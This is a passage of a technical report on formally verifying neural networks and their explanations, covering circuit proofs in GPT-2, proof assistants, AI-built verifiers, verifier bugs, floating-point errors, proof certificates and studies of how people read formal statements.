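| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

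The present total is 7. Freeing features 2 and 3 lowers it to no less than 4.5, so feature 1 alone is sufficient. Freeing feature 1 could reduce the total to zero, so this is the smallest sufficient set. Finding the smallest set is usually infeasible for an ordinary network, but here it took only one bound per feature and a sort.

Additive models save computation by ruling out interactions between features. The small network used throughout this report cannot be written as an additive model, because raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.6 to the margin when x2 is 0 but 1 when x2 is −1. An additive model for loan applications might lose little accuracy, but one for images would lose more, because a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours.

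Weight-sparse transformers apply a similar idea to circuits. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so there are fewer connections to trace. A small circuit in such a model still needs testing or proof. It also explains only the sparse model, and a dense model may solve the task differently.

Certified training keeps an ordinary design but rewards a network for outputs that are easy to bound. It can greatly reduce accuracy. One convolutional network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was correct on 57.2% of images, with proofs for 35.5%. Even after such training, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 properties, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

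### Replacing parts of a transformer with programs

Somani proposes choosing one narrow behaviour, finding or building a circuit for it, and proving four statements about that circuit on a stated list of prompts:

- It makes the same choice as a short reference program on every prompt.
- Changes that should not matter, such as different filler text, leave the choice the same.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one prompt.
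- Small changes to the activations just before the logits leave the choice the same.

The third statement guards against idle parts in a circuit, though a smaller circuit might still exist. A solver confirmed in 67 seconds that all four statements hold for the three-connection quotation-mark circuit at GPT-2's scale. They also hold for two circuits in a model with about 8,000 parameters, where each task has only 128 possible inputs.

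To make the proofs manageable, Somani replaced attention's usual softmax, which gives every token some weight, with sparsemax, which is made of straight-line pieces and gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant, replaced GPT-2's smoother activation function. These changes raised the model's loss from 3.134 to 3.197, and removing the normalisation layers raised it further to 3.206. The final model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was about 7% higher than the baseline's.

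Some of the changes to the architecture made verification much easier. When Somani retrained the small model with a substitute for normalisation, the robustness proof was inconclusive for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task. When he retrained it with no normalisation, the proof succeeded for all 128. For one quotation-mark circuit, removing the substitute also cut the solver's problem from about 113,000 logical statements per connection to 66,000. A circuit with programs in place of attention heads needed about 31,000.

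Getting the model to use the programs was difficult. When Somani installed a program and retrained the small model, the model recovered its behaviour by bypassing the program. When he changed the training to make the replaced heads matter, the mechanism moved to a later head. In both cases, a proof about the program would have been correct but would have described a part the model did not rely on.

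His method for the larger model freezes every parameter except those whose effect disappears when the program is removed, so training cannot create a new way to bypass the program. But the model scored high even with both original heads disabled, which showed that training can leave an existing bypass in place.

The method's guarantee doesn't apply to the original model or to prompts outside the list. Its running time also grows with the list, because the solver handles one prompt at a time. If ten positions in a prompt could each hold any of 100 words, there would be 10^20 prompts, and checking them at the same speed would take more than 100 billion years. Larger domains would need bounds that cover many prompts together, which brings back the problem of looseness.

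### Proof assistants and AI-written proofs

A verifier is a complicated program, and its proof may not apply to the network that people use. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen, including rounding and conversion to the verifier's format. The conversion may change how the network pads images or miss a branch of its code, in which case the proof can be valid but about a different function.

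TorchLean uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program. Users define a network once in Lean, then use that definition to run the network, train it and prove things about it. An outside verifier such as α,β-CROWN can still do the search. It then produces a certificate containing its bounds, and Lean checks the certificate against the definition.

This reduces how much software a user has to trust, but the proof doesn't cover the fast code that runs on graphics processors. An error there could still make the running network differ from the verified one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, in which even the winner received one penalty.

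TorchLean uses the same kinds of range and straight-line bounds as other tools. Checking a certificate does not tighten these bounds, so a property that they cannot prove remains unproved in Lean.

AI systems can reduce the labour involved. Language models now write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, shows that they can also write verifiers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 regular tasks, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties.

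Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its developers say its branch-and-bound solver may be new. Its success is good evidence that AI can build a competitive verifier quickly. But the best human-led tool still solved slightly more of the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that AI has found a way to bound large networks with less computation.

The Max-of-K proofs help to separate the effort of finding a proof from the computation needed to run it. An AI system might find the mechanism and write the argument much faster than people did, but the cubic proof would take just as much computation to run on each network. To reduce that computation, the AI would have to find a better argument.

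Some true properties of ReLU networks probably have no short proof that is quick to check, whether a person or an AI looks for it. Proving a property of a ReLU network is coNP-complete, so if every true property had such a proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt. The properties of a particular trained network may still have short proofs, and AI could be very useful in looking for them. So far, there is no clear evidence that AI-written proofs have reduced the computation needed to prove bounds on a large language model.

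### Bounded claims about frontier models

A guarantee that a frontier model never produces harmful output seems out of reach for two main reasons. First, nobody has a formula for "harmful" that a verifier could use as a postcondition. Second, even with such a formula, the bounds would have to cover every possible prompt, and GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 10^4,700 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but its bounds loosen as the region of inputs grows. The results for GPT-2 cover only small neighbourhoods or single layers, and frontier models are far larger.

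One argument is that a guarantee can be useful without covering a whole system. Engineers prove that one routine cannot corrupt memory without proving that the whole program is free of faults. Somani takes this position on circuits and limits every claim to a declared domain.

The reply is convincing when something keeps the inputs inside the domain. An aircraft system can check that distance and speed are within the verified ranges before it uses the network's output. But a chatbot's users can type anything, and a proof about 1,280 prompts doesn't cover any others. Somani's solver did find a counterexample outside the quotation-mark circuit's list.

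A possible compromise is to verify a small component that every input must pass through. The developers of the competition's sentence classifiers suggest using such networks as filters for larger language systems, for example to recognise requests for medical advice. For each known request, they encode its paraphrases as lists of 30 numbers and build a box around them. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier recognises everything in the box.

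Even at this size, α,β-CROWN proved the guarantee for only 418 of the 1,080 boxes. It found counterexamples in the other 662, though some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence. New paraphrases may also fall outside the boxes. A system could refuse any request whose code is not in a proved box, so that the guarantee applies to everything it accepts. But it would then refuse many ordinary requests, and its designers would still have to trust the unverified language model that produces the codes.

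## What a proved explanation tells its reader

Suppose a verifier has proved that sneezing and a headache are enough for a network to predict flu. A doctor who reads this still has to know which patients the proof covers, trust the verifier and understand what the proof means.

### Proofs about impossible inputs

A domain that is too narrow leaves out changes the reader cares about, such as an extra pen stroke in a digit. One that is too wide can force an explanation to include extra pixels because of images nobody would give the model. Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that tells images of a 0 from images of a 1. Changing the pixels outside an explanation for a 0 can produce a cat or a different digit. If the tree classifies any of these images as a 1, the explanation needs more pixels.

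The small network used in earlier sections shows how an explanation can depend on which inputs are allowed. At (0.5, −0.5) it predicts class 1 with a margin of 1. Over the whole domain, neither feature is sufficient alone, because lowering x1 to −0.9 makes the two classes tie and raising x2 to 1 makes class 2 win. The explanation therefore has to include both. Suppose, however, that x1 + x2 is never above zero in real data. With x1 held at 0.5, x2 can't rise above −0.5, so the margin is at least 1 and x1 alone is sufficient.

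Nobody has such a neat description of realistic inputs, so researchers train a detector to recognise them. If the detector accepts unrealistic inputs, the explanation still covers the real ones but may be longer than necessary. If it rejects real inputs, the proof doesn't cover those inputs. For example, the network predicts class 2 at (0.5, 0.7), and a detector that wrongly rejected this input would make x1 = 0.5 appear sufficient for class 1. A detector that rejected everything would make every feature set appear sufficient, including the empty one.

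The reader therefore needs evidence from tests that the detector is accurate. Amir and colleagues point out that recognising realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification task. Using a detector can also make explanations much harder to compute (see the section on worst-case difficulty). Amir and colleagues prove that a single neural network or decision tree can efficiently serve as both classifier and detector, but a linear classifier cannot unless P = NP. Combining the roles does not make the detector more accurate.

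### Verifiers that prove false statements

Ordinary benchmarks may not expose an unsound verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, the right answers to the verification competition's tasks are generally unknown. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verification tools for bugs by hiding counterexamples in networks. If a tool claims to prove that a network classifies every input near an example correctly, but a counterexample is hidden there, the tool has a bug. To hide each counterexample, they chose an input near an example and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training the network to resist attacks everywhere else nearby so that a quick search would find nothing. They kept only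 the counterexamples that much stronger attacks also failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

Three well-known verifiers failed:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" up to 10 of 20 false properties for networks with average pooling, which replaces patches of an image with their averages.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 19 of 20 for small vision transformers and 10 of 18 for networks with the tanh activation function.

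The first two tools computed bounds with the same software library, which wrongly assumed that pooling patches always sit side by side without overlapping. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between verifiers is thus weaker evidence when they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but the 2024 version made no false claims on the networks it supported. None of the tools made false claims about the fully connected networks or the ordinary convolutional ones, so the results do not suggest that most published proofs are wrong.

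Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. One construction begins with the function

t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. A network that starts this way gives a constant output over that range, however large and complicated the later layers are.

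Several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples for some of the 225 tasks, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This kind of error is easier to catch than a false proof, since anyone can run the supposed counterexample through the network. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found a more serious bug that made a popular verifier report false proofs. The developers have fixed it.

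Tolerances also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed a property's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, it still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof.

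Another response is to verify the verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the central component of a tool called VERAPAK always finishes and that its structure is correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that plug into this component.

### Exact numbers and real computers

Even a sound verifier can be wrong about the network people run, because of the rounding mentioned earlier. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of these steps, which can vary with the processor, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

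*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding to find errors in the results of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and almost none at another. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected the problem in all of these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed network would still round.

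These networks were sabotaged on purpose, so they show what an attacker can do and not how often rounding matters. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, has evidence on both. He studied a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors of its own. It certifies an input within a radius ε if

margin > L × ε,

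where L is an upper limit on how fast the margin can change with distance. L is usually an overestimate, which might have left enough room for the network's rounding errors.

Rounding errors can make a robustness certificate false, meaning that an image within the certified radius gets a different prediction. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search over ordinary test images found none. He then added large constants to the networks' last hidden layers and subtracted their effect afterwards, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly increases the rounding errors on a computer. The altered MNIST network was still 98.3% accurate. The certifier approved 9,549 test images, and at least 24 of them had a nearby image that got a different prediction.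 For CIFAR-10, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to undermine a proof if the margin is comfortable and the network comes from a trusted source. It is a serious concern if someone else supplied the weights and had a reason to cheat. Murray's own certifier requires the margin to exceed L × ε plus a bound on the rounding error, and it rejected every certificate he had shown to be false. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is separate and unverified.

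### Proofs that another program can check

Proof certificates, like those that George and colleagues check in Lean, reduce the need to trust a verifier. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate in the form of a tree whose branches are the cases the verifier checked. Each branch ends in a list of multipliers that combine inequalities into an obvious contradiction.

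The proof for the small network on the rectangle where x1 is between 0.3 and 1 and x2 is between −1 and 0 has two cases. In both, class 1 can fail to win only if the sum inside neuron g1 is zero or less.

| Case | A counterexample would need | Multipliers for x1 ≥ 0.3 and −x2 ≥ 0 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 off | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 ≤ 0 |
| h2 on | 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 ≤ 0 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.09 ≤ 0 |

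In the first row, for example, 0.5 times the first inequality plus 0.5 times the second gives 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 ≥ 0.15, which rules out a counterexample. A full certificate also needs short arguments that h1 is always on and g2 always off. Checking it takes only multiplication and addition, and does not depend on how the verifier found the numbers.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou and tested them on 180 queries about aircraft collision avoidance. The checker could not confirm 77 of the branch endings, probably because of numerical instability. The verdicts were right, so in these cases the certificates were less reliable than the verdicts.

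Later work addresses some of the weaknesses. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions, which removes rounding from the check, and proves that a contradiction in d variables never needs more than d + 1 inequalities. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) also proves the mathematical result its checker relies on. Certificate length is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because the number of cases can.

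Even a perfect certificate cannot make up for a badly chosen domain.

### Choosing among true explanations

Even a correct proof with a sensible domain can mislead if someone has picked it from many. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least five of ten criteria, and one applicant meets all ten. Any five criteria guarantee approval, but no four do, so the decision has 252 minimal sufficient sets, one for each way to choose five criteria from ten. With 20 criteria and a threshold of ten, there would be 184,756.

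If one of the ten criteria is the applicant's postcode, 126 of the 252 sets leave it out. A lender who prefers not to mention postcodes can always give one of these sets with its proof. The proof would be correct, but a reader who concluded that postcodes play no part in the lender's decisions would be wrong. This can also happen without dishonesty, because the set that the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the criteria.

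The 252 sets are all sufficient at once, so a reader who saw all of them would have a complete account. In the XOR circuits described earlier, by contrast, most of the competing accounts were incompatible, and a network could not be using all of them. Listing every sufficient set is rarely practical, but a summary can help. In this example, each criterion is in some of the sets but not all, so every criterion is relevant and none is indispensable. The corrected Shapley values, which count a feature only when it makes a set sufficient, would give each criterion a score of 0.1. These summaries take far more computation than a single explanation. A safeguard that takes less computation is to let the reader choose the order of testing, for example by asking for a set that avoids the postcode if possible and one that includes it.

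### Whether people understand formal statements

Researchers often assume that a statement in formal logic is easy to interpret because every symbol has a precise meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed this for temporal logic, a language for rules about what must happen and when, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win. The possible answers were "yes", "no, because some plans lose" and "no, because no plan can follow the rules". Each person judged 30 cases and earned more for correct answers.

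Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Participants tended to approve the rules, so they did better on good rules and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. If so, readers could easily make the same mistake with any claim about every input in a set.

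Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. Each case showed the rules as a formula, an English version or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

*STL*, a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), tested whether training could help people do better. It had 55 participants, longer rules and only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Two groups had to draw example paths before answering, and software checked one group's paths against the rules. These groups got 66% and 67% right, while a control group that drew nothing got 62%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The overall score of 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because the chance of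 guessing correctly was higher.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic wrote formal queries about an AI agent's behaviour, and the system returned matching video clips. Most understood the queries and improved with practice, although some had trouble with the syntax. This task is easier, since watching matching clips does not require reasoning about every possible behaviour, but the results suggest that concrete examples help.

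None of these studies used explanations of a neural network's predictions, and an explanation such as "Sneezing and a headache guarantee a prediction of flu" is much easier to read than a rule with 40 symbols. But the participants' task resembles that of someone reading a verified invariant. The verifier can establish that the invariant is true, but the reader still has to judge whether it rules out the failures that matter.

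### Wrong explanations and trust

Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. This result is a reason not to judge an explanation's quality by how much people trust it, but it does not show how much a convincing but false explanation raises trust.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) asked people about incorrect explanations from a self-driving car, and did not find enough evidence that such explanations would make more than 60% of people less comfortable. This is weak evidence that errors are harmless, since a large share of the participants could have been bothered without reaching that threshold. The question was also about explanations that people knew to be incorrect. Errors that passengers never notice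 are more dangerous, and an experiment on them would have to compare trust in true and false explanations that look equally good.

### Interpretability as prediction

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition that does not depend on trust. A model is interpretable to a user if the user can predict what it will do. More precisely, there are two ways to get from an input to an answer in human terms:

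1. Run the model on the input, then translate its output.
2. Translate the input, then let the user work out the answer.

For example, a model might receive an image of the digit 0 in black and output 1, which translates to "even". The user learns that the image is "not a one" and "not red", and works out from this whether the number is even. The model is fully interpretable to that user if the user's answer matches the model's for every input, and partly interpretable if they match for only some.

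The definition makes interpretability measurable and ties it to a particular person. But a full check needs one case for every possible input, which means 2^D cases for D yes-or-no features. For images of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, that is 2^100 cases, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion images per second, a user would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Barbiero and colleagues suggest reducing the number of cases by building models that first turn the input into a few concepts, such as "red" or "round", and then decide from those alone. Ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 cases. For this to work, the concepts must keep all the information relevant to the task, and the model must apply each one as the user would. Much of the original difficulty remains in the second condition, because the model still has to recognise "red" correctly in every possible image.

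A verifier can also reduce the work by checking a whole region with one query. If a user expects the small network to output class 1 whenever x1 − x2 exceeds 4/7, the bound derived earlier confirms this throughout the domain. However, this requires an equally precise expectation, which users rarely have about photographs or text.

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) later decided that prediction was "essential (but not enough)", pointing out that a user can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works inside. They now also require the model to discard irrelevant information, use concepts that mean the same to people, and have a form the user can reason about. This last requirement makes readability part of the definition. A person who can only think in weighted sums, for example, needs a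 model that is a weighted sum.

### Readable and true

There is a good case for making readability a separate requirement, because an explanation is meant to help someone understand. A proof that nobody can follow, such as one about the pattern of 491 neurons, may provide assurance but doesn't explain anything to its reader.

A readable account can still be false, and making a proof readable can introduce claims that nobody has proved. Suppose a verifier has proved that "these 181 pixels guarantee the prediction if no other pixel changes by more than 0.05". If somebody interprets this as "the network recognises the digit by its top stroke", people will remember the interpretation, even though the verifier hasn't checked it.

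Both sides can be right if readability means that readers draw correct conclusions, not that they find the explanation convincing. In the experiments on temporal logic, participants preferred the English version of the rules but were no more accurate with it. A fair test of a proved explanation would give people new inputs, some inside the proof's domain and some outside it, and ask what, if anything, the proof guarantees about each.
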